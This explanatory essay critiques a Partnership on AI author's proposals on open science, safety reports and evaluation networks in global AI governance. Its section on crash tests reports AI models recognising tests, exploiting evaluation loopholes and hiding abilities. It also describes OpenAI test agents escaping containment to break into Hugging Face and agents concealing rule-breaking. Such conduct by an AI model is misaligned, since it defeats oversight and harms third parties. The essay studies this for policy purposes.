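CERN's existing members must unanimously approve any new one. It now has 25 members, and Israel is the only one outside Europe, according to CERN's *Our Member States*. Another 11 countries, including Brazil, India and Pakistan, are associates. The United States and Japan are observers. Neither China nor any African country is a member or an associate.

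CERN's membership terms are generous to small countries. Each member has one vote on the governing Council but pays according to its national income. CERN's *2026 Annual Contributions* lists a total of 1.23 billion Swiss francs from members, of which Germany pays 20.4%, the UK 15.1% and France 13.0%. Germany pays about 120 times as much as Estonia.

Many CERN users work in countries without a seat on its Council. According to CERN (2025), 2,101 of its users worked at American institutes at the end of 2024, more than in any member state, and one worked at an Algerian institute. CERN therefore supports Finlay's claim about evidence more strongly than her claim about participation. A physicist in Chicago can help produce and check the results, but the US government has no vote on which machine to build next.

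European countries pooled their money in CERN partly so that they could compete, and national competition continued after it was founded. Its founders wanted to stop European physicists from leaving for America, and CERN later raced Fermilab, an American laboratory, to find the Higgs boson.

Politics has also limited who can take part. CERN suspended Russia's observer status two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 (Physics Today, *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine*, 2024). In December 2023 its Council decided to let cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus expire (CERN, 2023). The Russian agreement ended on 30 November 2024, and roughly 500 scientists at Russian institutions lost access (Chemistry World, 2024). CERN kept working with Russians employed elsewhere and made an exception for an international nuclear laboratory near Moscow.

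The decision was made for good reasons, but it shows that researchers can lose access to shared infrastructure because of their government's actions. The procedure was at least better than the one Anthropic's foreign customers faced in June 2026, because the member governments decided together, gave their reason publicly and allowed Russia almost a year's notice.

### A CERN for AI

Several people have proposed a similar laboratory for AI. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, is among the most detailed plans. It proposes a European institution to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI, at a cost of €30–35 billion over the first three years. That is roughly eight times as much per year as CERN's members pay.

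Representatives of the member countries would have ultimate control. Two independent expert boards would advise them, one on whether the work still served the mission and the other on scaling up and deploying models. The first members would be the EU and its neighbours in the European Economic Area, with trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. The money would come from the EU, member countries and companies, and from licensing technology and renting out computing power. Elsewhere, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations estimates that the laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, on no more than five campuses.

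The plan resembles CERN more in its pooled funding than in its openness. Petropoulos and colleagues want in-house teams, partly for security, and membership tiers to protect sensitive technology. They also present the laboratory as a way for Europe to catch up with the United States, so they are not choosing infrastructure over competition.

Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, likes the idea but writes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and nations. The European blueprint supplies a budget, a legal form and a set of boards, but it is harder to see why a company with a leading model, or the government that hosts it, would share its best work with a laboratory set up to compete with it. Particle physicists rarely face this problem because measurements such as those of the Higgs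 boson have no commercial market.

European governments may not build it anyway. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in February 2025 that she had launched the idea, but Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of what Europe needs.

### The human genome

The Human Genome Project is Finlay's best example. Publicly funded laboratories in several countries began it in 1990 and aimed to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA by 2005. At a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, the project's leaders agreed to put new stretches of more than 1,000 letters into public databases as soon as possible, in practice usually within a day. Scientists normally keep data to themselves until they have published a paper, but the Bermuda rules let anyone use the sequence before the people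 who produced it had published anything about it.

In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter founded a company, Celera, to sequence the human genome sooner than the public project and sell access to the results. The public project moved its target up to 2003 and planned to release a rough draft before then. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000 and published them in February 2001. Celera used the public project's data in its draft, but the public project did not have the same access to Celera's data.

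The public genome project kept up with a secretive rival even though it released its data daily, which helped that rival. But the race also sped up the public project, so openness doesn't fully explain its timing.

What happened afterwards provides better evidence. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that were in the public domain from the start. Celera's restrictions on a gene lasted two years at most, until the public project sequenced it too, but Williams still found 20 to 30% less later research and product development on Celera's genes. Because secrecy slowed progress, Finlay could have made a stronger claim about basic data that many people can build on.

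### Protein structures and AlphaFold

Proteins are chains that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Since 1971 a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, has collected the shapes that researchers work out by experiment. By 2020 it held about 170,000 structures, and DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on them. That year AlphaFold 2 easily won CASP, a regular contest in which teams predict structures that experimenters have found but not yet published.

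DeepMind released AlphaFold's code in 2021. AlphaFold has since predicted more than 200 million protein structures, and over 3 million researchers use them, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

Finlay writes that such breakthroughs "happened when research was done openly", which is only half true of the protein work. Thousands of scientists shared their data in a public archive for 50 years, and an open contest gave everyone the same test. But a private company made the breakthrough, developing the system in-house and publishing the method afterwards. The breakthrough required the public archive but not an institution like CERN.

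The next version was less open. When Google DeepMind described AlphaFold 3 in Nature in May 2024, it withheld the code and offered a website with a daily limit and a ban on commercial use. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest because they could not properly check or build on the work. In November the company released the code and gave academics the trained parameters on request for non-commercial research. By then, other groups had spent months building their own versions. The restriction slowed outsiders down, but Google DeepMind had a commercial reason for it: a sister company, Isomorphic Labs, uses the technology to design drugs. Companies that expect to lose such an advantage may invest less, an objection Finlay doesn't address.

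### Climate models

Climate researchers share experiments as well as data. Since 1995, modelling centres around the world have taken part in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project. Each centre runs its own model on the same tasks, such as simulating the climate since 1850 or the effect of suddenly quadrupling the carbon dioxide in the air. The centres publish their output in a common format, so anyone can compare the models with each other and with weather records.

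In the latest completed round, some models simulated much more warming than other evidence suggested. Researchers could see this because the results were public and comparable. The climate panel's 2021 report didn't simply average the models.

The project is relevant to AI because it does not depend on open code. Some centres publish their models' source code and others license it only to partners, but all of them run the same experiments and share the results. AI companies could do the same without giving away their models.

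Each round of coordinated climate modelling takes several years because the centres must agree on the experiments, prepare identical inputs and run them on supercomputers. That is too slow for AI. Language models, unlike climate models, can also memorise the answers to a published test during training. The Panel notes that evaluators increasingly keep their test questions private for this reason. Since publishing the questions can ruin a test, evaluators have to withhold them while still publishing their methods and scores.

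### What openness means for an AI model

People use "open" for several different things in AI. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report* (2026) calls the meaning of open source in AI unresolved, and describes the G7 as actively looking at the question after its June meeting. The UN Panel's comparison of four kinds of model is a useful guide:

| Kind of model | What is open | Outsiders' control | Developer's ability to limit misuse |
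|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | Nothing substantial | None | As high as it gets, but still insufficient |
| Open-weight | The final trained parameters | Medium | Almost none |
| Open-source | The parameters and some of what others need to reproduce them, such as training data | Medium to high | Almost none |
| Openly developed (rare) | The whole process | As high as it gets | Almost none |

A developer loses most of its ability to limit misuse when it releases a model's trained parameters, or weights. Anyone can then retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't see who is doing so. Publishing the training data as well gives outsiders more control but, according to the Panel's ratings, does not further reduce the developer's ability to prevent misuse. Researchers who want to know why a model behaves as it does most need the training data and code. *Who gets to understand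 AI?* (2026), from Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, distinguishes models that people can use and adapt from Ai2's own fully open releases, which include both.

The comparison leaves out the option closest to Finlay's wording, which is for a company to keep its weights private but publish its safety methods, test results and an account of what went wrong. Outsiders would gain knowledge but not control. This is much less risky than publishing the weights, as long as the company leaves out working jailbreaks.

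Finlay's claim about progress is plausible for this kind of publication. A better technique for detecting deception does more good if every laboratory can use it, and other researchers may find flaws in it. Preparing the results for publication would take some staff time, but not much compared with training a model.

Even if Finlay is right that openness speeds progress, that may be a poor reason to release model weights. Faster progress on the genome was almost entirely welcome, but faster progress in AI might include faster progress in cyberattacks or in designing pathogens. Developers also can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

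There are still good arguments for releasing weights. The Panel points out that users of open-weight models can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and that the producer can't revoke access. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) uses the June American order against Anthropic's models to argue that dependence on foreign systems is a danger. Open weights can also help defenders. *Openness as Antidote* (2026), from Columbia's Institute of Global Politics, reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used a Chinese open-weight model to help analyse and contain a break-in by OpenAI agents in July 2026.

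*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which developers release more of a model as they demonstrate that it is safe. This is sensible for most models, but someone has to decide what evidence of safety is enough, and a mistaken release could not be undone.

### Which kind Finlay means

The transparency Finlay asks for in her essay sounds like publishing methods and results. She never mentions model weights and doesn't explain what the infrastructure would be.

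Her organisation, Partnership on AI, was more specific in its October 2023 *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which sets out up to 22 practices for developers, depending on how capable a model is and how they release it. It advises developers of frontier models to start with staged releases and restricted access, and says open release "may become viable" later if they demonstrate adequate safeguards. It also warns that a developer who has released a model's weights can't, in effect, shut down the systems that others build with those weights.

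Under the same guidance, developers should publish a list of a model's "key ingredients", including its computing power, architecture and approach to training data. They should also publish how they tested the model, what they found and what the tests missed. For frontier models, they can leave out findings that would be dangerous to share. In a later paper on open models, Partnership on AI (2024) uses "openness" to mean the release of weights, and notes that closed models give providers more ways to respond to misuse.

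The most reasonable reading is therefore that Finlay wants open publication about all models but caution about releasing the weights of the most capable ones. She should have said so in the essay, because a government official who reads "open science" could take it as support for releasing everything, which PAI does not advise.

The guidance is voluntary, and several Chinese companies that release powerful open-weight models are not PAI partners. PAI consulted more than 40 institutions, but of the 15 working group members it names, eight came from technology companies and all came from organisations based in Europe or North America. By Finlay's own standard, a wider group should help decide when a frontier model is safe to release, especially since the Panel considers the Global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse.

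### What the infrastructure would consist of

If governments took up the third proposal, computing power would be the largest expense. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that published models are not enough, because only a few organisations have the resources to run, adapt and oversee them, and calls for public institutions to provide those resources. Training frontier models would take something like the €30 billion laboratory, but a shared cluster where universities could test and study existing models would cost far less.

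Researchers would also need shared data. The Protein Data Bank is a good precedent, since it began small and became valuable through decades of deposits in standard formats. An AI equivalent could hold test results, reports of failures and data sets in neglected languages. It would first need a common standard for analysing companies' records of how people use AI without exposing private conversations, and the Panel finds that none exists.

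Some research requires access to the internals of a company's model. One technique, for example, uses a model's internal activity to predict whether it is being honest. Outsiders can apply it to a closed model only if the developer gives them access. Partnership on AI recommends that external evaluators get enough access, computing power and time before a model's release. Controlled access would give researchers much of the benefit of open weights without the permanent risk of releasing them, but the company would choose who gets access unless governments set the terms.

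CERN is also a useful funding model. A treaty requires its members to contribute, on a scale that its Council resets every three years, while the UN Panel depends on voluntary contributions. Even at CERN, openness took time and money. According to CERN, its general policy on open access to publications dates from 2014, and its policy on releasing data from the Large Hadron Collider dates from 2020. It now pays centrally so that anyone can read its researchers' main articles, according to CERN's *Open Access to Publications*.

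If every country contributed on a scale based on national income, the United States would be the largest contributor. Its vote on the UN Panel suggests it might stay out. China would then be the largest contributor, which some of the remaining governments might like even less.

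## The safety reports and testing institutes Finlay wants to connect

Finlay's first two proposals are to bring together three reports on AI safety that "have been largely moving in isolation", and to link the UN Panel with the Evaluation Network, the group of government institutes that test AI. These would cost far less than new infrastructure for open science, because they start from work that governments and researchers already do.

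### The three reports

Finlay's "UK-funded State of AI Safety report" is almost certainly the International AI Safety Report. The British government owns the copyright, and its AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The report's contact address at the UK's science ministry still contains the words "AI State of Science". Governments started the project at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and the first edition came out in January 2025.

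The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February. Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN Panel, led a team of more than 30 writers. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The countries include China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda but not the United States, although several of the writers work at American universities. The advisers gave technical feedback, and the writers had the final say. Like the UN Panel, the writers make no policy recommendations.

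The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. It deals with malicious use, malfunctions, and wider effects such as those on jobs. The 2026 edition is narrower than the first, which also discussed bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio writes in his foreword that focusing more closely on risks from the most advanced AI would help the report complement the UN Panel's work.

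*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Wilfred and colleagues, 2025) sets out what researchers should find out next, and builds explicitly on the International AI Safety Report. It began at a conference that Singapore hosted in April 2025, and has over 100 experts from 11 countries behind it, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's AI site.

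Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), the resulting update, has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It sorts research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them, and making society more resilient when something goes wrong. The last area is new, added because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. One priority is to measure how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker could already do. A companion report covers AI agents, which can plan and act with little supervision.

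The Global South AI Safety Report had not appeared by early December 2026, but it isn't late. In its newsletter issue *Announcing the Global South AI Safety Report* (2026), the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab said in May that it hoped to launch the first edition before the AI summit in Switzerland in 2027. The group is acting for the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which launched at India's AI summit in February, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026).

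The new report will examine how people in the Global South build, use and maintain AI, which harms are specific to those settings, and where existing safety frameworks fall short. Its organisers also plan to use the findings for advocacy, which the UN Panel could not do.

| | Mandate | Authors | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Governments at the Bletchley summit | Independent writers under Bengio | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI |
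| Singapore Consensus | None from governments collectively; Singapore convenes it | Researchers, companies, officials and civil society | Priorities for technical safety research |
| Global South AI Safety Report | A network of Global South organisations | A team under two co-chairs, with an advisory panel | How AI is used in the Global South, and the harms |
| UN Panel | The UN General Assembly | 40 members | Opportunities, risks and impacts, except military ones |

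### How isolated they are

Many of the same people work on these reports. Bengio also sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. Vukosi Marivate, a South African member of the Panel, co-chairs the Global South report with Kalika Bali. Two more Panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, and another, Leslie Teo, contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

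The overlap goes beyond the Panel. Stephen Casper helped write the International AI Safety Report, and Sören Mindermann was Bengio's scientific adviser on it, before both became lead writers of the Singapore Consensus. Digital Futures Lab reviewed a draft of the International AI Safety Report, and its founder, Urvashi Aneja, contributed to the Singapore Consensus. Finlay and her PAI colleague Madhulika Srikumar also contributed to the Consensus, though Finlay doesn't mention this in her essay.

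Casper and Mindermann present the Singapore Consensus as a complement to the International AI Safety Report. The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also cites the International AI Safety Report repeatedly, including its warning that the public largely depends on developers' goodwill for assurance that AI is safe.

"Isolation" is therefore the wrong word for the first two reports, and it is too early to say whether it fits the third. Finlay's case is stronger if she means the connections are informal. They depend on who happens to serve on which committee, and no group has to respond when another reaches a different conclusion.

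If the UN Panel repeats a finding from the International AI Safety Report, it may have relied on that report, but a minister who reads both may think that two groups reached the finding separately. Bengio helped to lead both. He is only one of 40 Panel members, but he has ultimate responsibility for the International AI Safety Report. The Panel could make its agreement with the report more informative by saying which findings it had checked against the original studies.

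### What a single report might lose

Finlay asks for "coherence" rather than a merger. She hopes a roadmap from the Global Dialogue will join the three efforts into a shared foundation. That could mean only common definitions, but it could also create pressure for a single account of what matters.

Researchers saw this danger before the UN Panel existed. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and their co-authors recommended two separate assessments. The UN would run a broad one with close involvement from governments, while independent scientists would write a faster one about the risks of advanced AI. They wanted the two groups to coordinate, but warned that linking them too closely could slow the scientists down and make the UN process less inclusive. Governments now have a similar arrangement, though they play a smaller role in the UN's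 assessment than the paper proposed.

A merged report could leave out a real disagreement over what AI safety covers. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Liz Orembo (2026) of the policy group Research ICT Africa objects to the assumption that countries already agree on what safety is. Orembo argues that the global agenda increasingly measures one category of risk and overlooks others. In its submission to the Global Dialogue, the Global South Network similarly asked for more attention to environmental harm and the concentration of power, and for alternatives to tests designed for Western settings.

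International reports can miss gaps in the auditing of AI systems. Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing*, found fewer than 20 independent or commissioned audits published in the past decade on AI systems in use across Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and Asia-Pacific, although governments there have documented hundreds of public-sector algorithms. Auditors examined one model that scores child-welfare risk and another that matches people with jobs, but nobody has released the results.

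In the systems she studied, Alexandra Magaard found models scoring groups of people who were missing from the training data, bias that persisted after developers removed attributes such as race or sex, and performance claims that did not hold up once she considered how common the condition was. For example, a hospital system might catch 90% of patients with an infection and correctly clear 90% of those without it. If 100 of 10,000 patients had the infection, the system would correctly flag 90 of them, but also 990 patients without it. Only one alarm in 12 would be right, even though the system is 90% accurate overall.

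The International AI Safety Report would not normally cover a system like this, because the system does only one job and is far from the frontier. Bengio's team has good reasons to focus more narrowly, since a short report on a few severe risks is easier to keep accurate. But if that focus became the world's definition of AI safety, ministries could follow it closely and never check the algorithms they already use.

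Some of this disagreement is about values, as it was among PAI's members over facial recognition, so more evidence won't remove it. A better use of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would be to compare the reports and publish where and why they differ. The panel describes its job as documenting scientific disagreements as well as consensus. The reports could also use common definitions and draw on shared incident data while remaining separate.

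### Why AI has no crash tests

Finlay's comparison with road safety is about measurement. In an official crash test, the authorities set the same speed and barrier for every manufacturer's car, and instruments in the dummies measure forces known to injure people, so buyers can compare two cars without trusting either company.

AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, for which independent assessment is standard. Even a developer that tests honestly may choose methods that make its own model look good.

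Tests also become less useful as models improve. The best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95% in 2026. A model that scores 95% gets about ten questions wrong, and one that scores 97% gets about six wrong. Chance could easily explain that difference. Researchers call such a test saturated because it no longer separates a very good model from a better one.

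Harder replacement tests don't stay difficult for long either. Researchers designed the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam to be difficult for general-purpose models, but the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Cars have been built to do this. American regulators revealed in 2015 that Volkswagen had deliberately programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. The UN Panel warns that AI models could hide dangerous abilities with or without human instructions. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that models more often told tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations than before, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

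In July 2026, an evaluation itself caused harm when agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a separate company. METR, a non-profit evaluator that investigated, concluded in August that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the evaluation calculated their scores.

The UN Panel made this the subject of its first thematic brief. The announcement, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gave two explanations. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but found that stopping this incident did not ensure that people could reliably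 control more capable agents.

The incident complicates Finlay's proposal because more testing is not automatically safer. An institute that evaluates powerful agents needs secure facilities as well as good questions. Qinghua Lu, a Panel member, pointed out that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity already have useful practices, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but added that these might not be enough as agents improve.

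Even a secure, difficult and honest test may measure the wrong thing. A high score on biology questions doesn't establish that a model would help a novice make a pathogen, because the novice would also need materials and practical skill. To test whether it would help, researchers run uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only, say, an internet search. These studies measure the risk more directly, but they take more time and money than a quiz that a computer can mark.

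### What the Evaluation Network does

Finlay calls the Evaluation Network one of the most tangible policy innovations to come from the AI summits. Governments founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. China, India and the countries of Latin America are not members, and Kenya is the only member from Africa.

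The members changed the name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the UK became coordinator for 2026. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus on measurement to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name drops "Safety", and the Network now often talks about helping businesses and governments adopt AI with confidence. Better measurement can serve both safety and adoption, but a company choosing a chatbot needs different tests from a government worried about bioweapons.

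UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement from the San Diego meeting. Most are basic good practice, such as stating a test's purpose, reporting uncertainty and letting others repeat the work. The members also agreed that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may not work equally well everywhere. They could not settle how much to publish about tests of dangerous abilities, or how to test a whole AI system instead of the model inside it.

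In July 2026 the Network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). An evaluator who follows it would work roughly like this:

1. Decide why the test is necessary and which decision it should inform.
2. Define exactly what to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions.
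3. Choose an existing test, and check that it isn't saturated and that the model is unlikely to have seen the answers during training.
4. Fix the scoring rules, so that every model faces the same standard.
5. Try different prompts and settings to find out what the model can really do. A poorly worded question may make a capable model look weak.
6. Run the test, keep records and look for errors. If an AI model marks the answers, compare a sample of its marks with human judgments.

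This is sensible advice that a new evaluator in Nairobi or Seoul could use straight away. But it covers only tests that a computer can mark, and mostly tests of what models can do. It leaves out tests of how models tend to behave, attempts to break their safeguards, uplift studies, most of the special problems of testing agents, and how to interpret the results. This includes most of what Finlay would need for her crash tests, though the Network may cover these subjects later and plans to pay particular attention to agents next.

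The guidance is also voluntary, so companies can ignore it unless a government puts it into a law, a contract or a code of practice. The Network can't order a company to hand over a model or delay a release, though some members have more power at home. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results hold outside the test.

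### Testing safeguards in ten languages

The joint tests by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes are the best evidence that countries can measure AI together. In the first, a pilot, the Network ran a model on two testing platforms to see how differences in method affected the results. The second, in early 2025, is more relevant to Finlay because it was about language. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

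The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes an effort to make evaluation work better across languages. The institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated thousands of prompts on topics such as privacy and violent crime, and included attempts to bypass the models' safety rules. Both an AI model and human reviewers judged the answers.

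The models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the AI judge was more reliable in some cases than in others. If the judge handles Telugu poorly, an institute could give a good safety score to a model that is unsafe in Telugu. Literal translation also caused problems, because a prompt may need local details to mean the same thing in another language.

This exercise supports Finlay's claim about participation better than anything in her essay, and it also supports Bogantes Zamora's point about what a small group overlooks. The institutes needed people who knew the languages, so wider participation improved the evidence itself. But adding another country wouldn't necessarily improve every test, since a Kiswahili speaker adds a lot to a test of Kiswahili safeguards but not necessarily to one about computer chips.

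The third exercise moved on to agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. The United States belongs to the Network but is not on the published lists of participants for the second and third exercises.

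### What a link with the UN Panel could add

The UN Panel has no laboratory, and critics have faulted it for relying on developers' own results. The institutes, which don't sell AI, could give it independent results. In return, the Panel could tell the institutes what its members think is missing from current tests. This would be a good exchange and would need no new treaty.

Language is an obvious place to start. In November 2026 the Panel issued a brief on building AI capacity, which again noted that AI performs worse and has weaker safeguards in many languages. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, test sets that native speakers help write let countries check how well systems work in their own languages. The Panel could identify languages with many speakers and few tests, local universities could write the questions, and the institutes could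 help run the tests. The Panel's job is to review existing research, so it probably could not commission the work itself.

Magaard argues that the shortage of audits in the Global South is at root a funding problem, because expertise develops where somebody pays for it, and nobody currently has to. She wants the development agencies and foundations that fund much of the region's AI to make independent evaluation a condition of their grants. This is more practical than an agreement about what to measure, since a shared definition of a good audit is of little use to a country where nobody has commissioned one.

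Confidentiality is a harder obstacle. Institutes that test unreleased models depend on developers for access, and a developer may refuse if the results could reach 40 outside experts. Some test details are also dangerous to share. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes "selective disclosure", a proposal from Canada's institute. Evaluators would publish a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive data, such as questions about biological weapons or successful ways around a model's safeguards. The UN Panel could then cite the conclusions but not fully check them. Trusting government institutes instead of companies would be an improvement, but it falls short of the open scrutiny Finlay wants.

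Rivalry between governments adds to the problem. A British security official deciding whether to share a cyberattack test is unlikely to be reassured that the Panel's Chinese, Russian and Iranian members serve in a personal capacity. The two most important countries in AI also take part in different combinations of these projects:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Government nominated an adviser | Government did not; American researchers took part |
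| Singapore Consensus 2026 | Universities, companies and a state research academy contributed | Companies and researchers contributed |
| Evaluation Network | Not a member | Member, but not listed in the second or third joint test |
| UN Panel | Two members | Two members, but the government voted against the appointments |

The Singapore Consensus is the most encouraging entry in the table for Finlay. Its contributors include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Casper and Mindermann argue that companies and countries that compete on capabilities often still share an interest in research on managing risks, as long as nobody has to reveal sensitive intellectual property. But agreeing on research questions is easier than letting a rival inspect a model.

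American policy is hard to predict. The Trump administration rejects a UN role in assessing AI, so it could object if the Network worked formally with the Panel. It has also reversed itself once over the British institute's access to unreleased models. Yet the Network's July guidance builds largely on a document from NIST, the American standards agency. The United States can contribute a lot to common methods without joining every exercise, but the other members would be wise not to depend on its taking part.

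Testing open-weight models would avoid several of these obstacles. An institute can download one and test it without the developer's permission, publish most of the results, and let universities elsewhere repeat the work. The language exercise already did this with two models. Casper and Mindermann estimate that the best open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, so the tests would miss the newest dangers. But the tests would cover models that people use in many poorer countries, including Chinese models, and China would not have to join the Network first.

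## The Geneva meeting and what came of it

In her July essay, Finlay said the Geneva meeting should end in a shared commitment to rigorous, inclusive scientific consensus-building. Governments made no such commitment at the meeting on 6 and 7 July 2026. They could hardly have done so, because the General Assembly had set up the Global Dialogue for discussion and gave it no text to negotiate.

### Two days a year

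The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside another UN conference in Geneva or New York, according to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025). It produces a summary by the co-chairs and contributes to other UN processes, as Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains. The President of the General Assembly appoints the co-chairs, who in 2026 were ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia.

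Governments don't have to accept each sentence of a co-chairs' summary, as they would with a negotiated declaration, so those that disagree about almost everything can attend without conceding anything. But when the co-chairs report agreement, they are describing what they heard, and no government has signed the summary.

Tammsaar had hoped for more. He told IT-Online that the meeting should spark "AI's San Francisco moment", presumably a reference to the 1945 conference that founded the UN, where governments negotiated for about two months and then signed a treaty.

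Attendance figures for the Geneva meeting differ. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* adds more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. By the UN's count, at least 30 of the 193 member states sent nobody, so Tanner and colleagues were wrong to write that all 193 sat at the same table, though the meeting was still far broader than the lunch at Évian.

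The Dialogue's future is less secure than the UN Panel's. Participants at the Brookings discussion in July pointed out that the Panel has a three-year term, while the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. Finlay expects the Dialogue to turn the Panel's evidence into policy direction, but it will end after that meeting unless the Assembly renews its mandate.

### What governments asked for

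The co-chairs spent six months consulting before Geneva and received over 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, only governments ranked capacity-building first. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the computing power, skills and institutions to use and govern AI. Most other groups ranked safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

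This result is awkward for Finlay because governments, given a chance to set out what they needed, put first something her three July proposals barely address. Shared infrastructure for open science could build capacity if universities in poorer countries could use it, but she didn't present it that way. Including the people AI affects in making the rules means accepting that they may also change the agenda.

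But a ranking does not measure how much governments care about lower-ranked items. The two priorities also overlap. The UN Panel found that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models, so a ministry that wants safe AI may sensibly ask for engineers before a safety standard.

Governments' statements in Geneva also showed how far apart they were. The European Union came closest to Finlay's position. In its statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, argued that the political debate on AI was outpacing the empirical one. He said governments were making important decisions on the basis of projections, advocacy and competitive pressure, and he wanted discussion to start from "a credible, independent scientific baseline". His test of success was much easier to meet than Finlay's. He proposed to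 judge the meeting by how clearly it set out the opportunities and challenges, and by whether participants showed they were willing to keep working together.

China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and to concentrate on capacity-building. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), he defined digital sovereignty as countries' right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides". That appealed to governments that had just seen Washington switch off two American models. But China was also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. At a conference in Shanghai later that month, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. The Brookings participants noticed that the signatories included few African countries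 and no Western ones, and considered the event more about appearances than clear commitments.

The United States sent working-level officials. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, talked about adoption, economic growth and deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty. In February, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had named the Global Dialogue as one of too many international forums that keep up "a general atmosphere of fear" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He also said at the summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

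Smaller countries could work with both Washington and the UN. Costa Rica's minister chaired the safety session with Finlay, and El Salvador's ambassador co-chaired the whole Dialogue. Both countries had joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain initiative, less than two weeks earlier.

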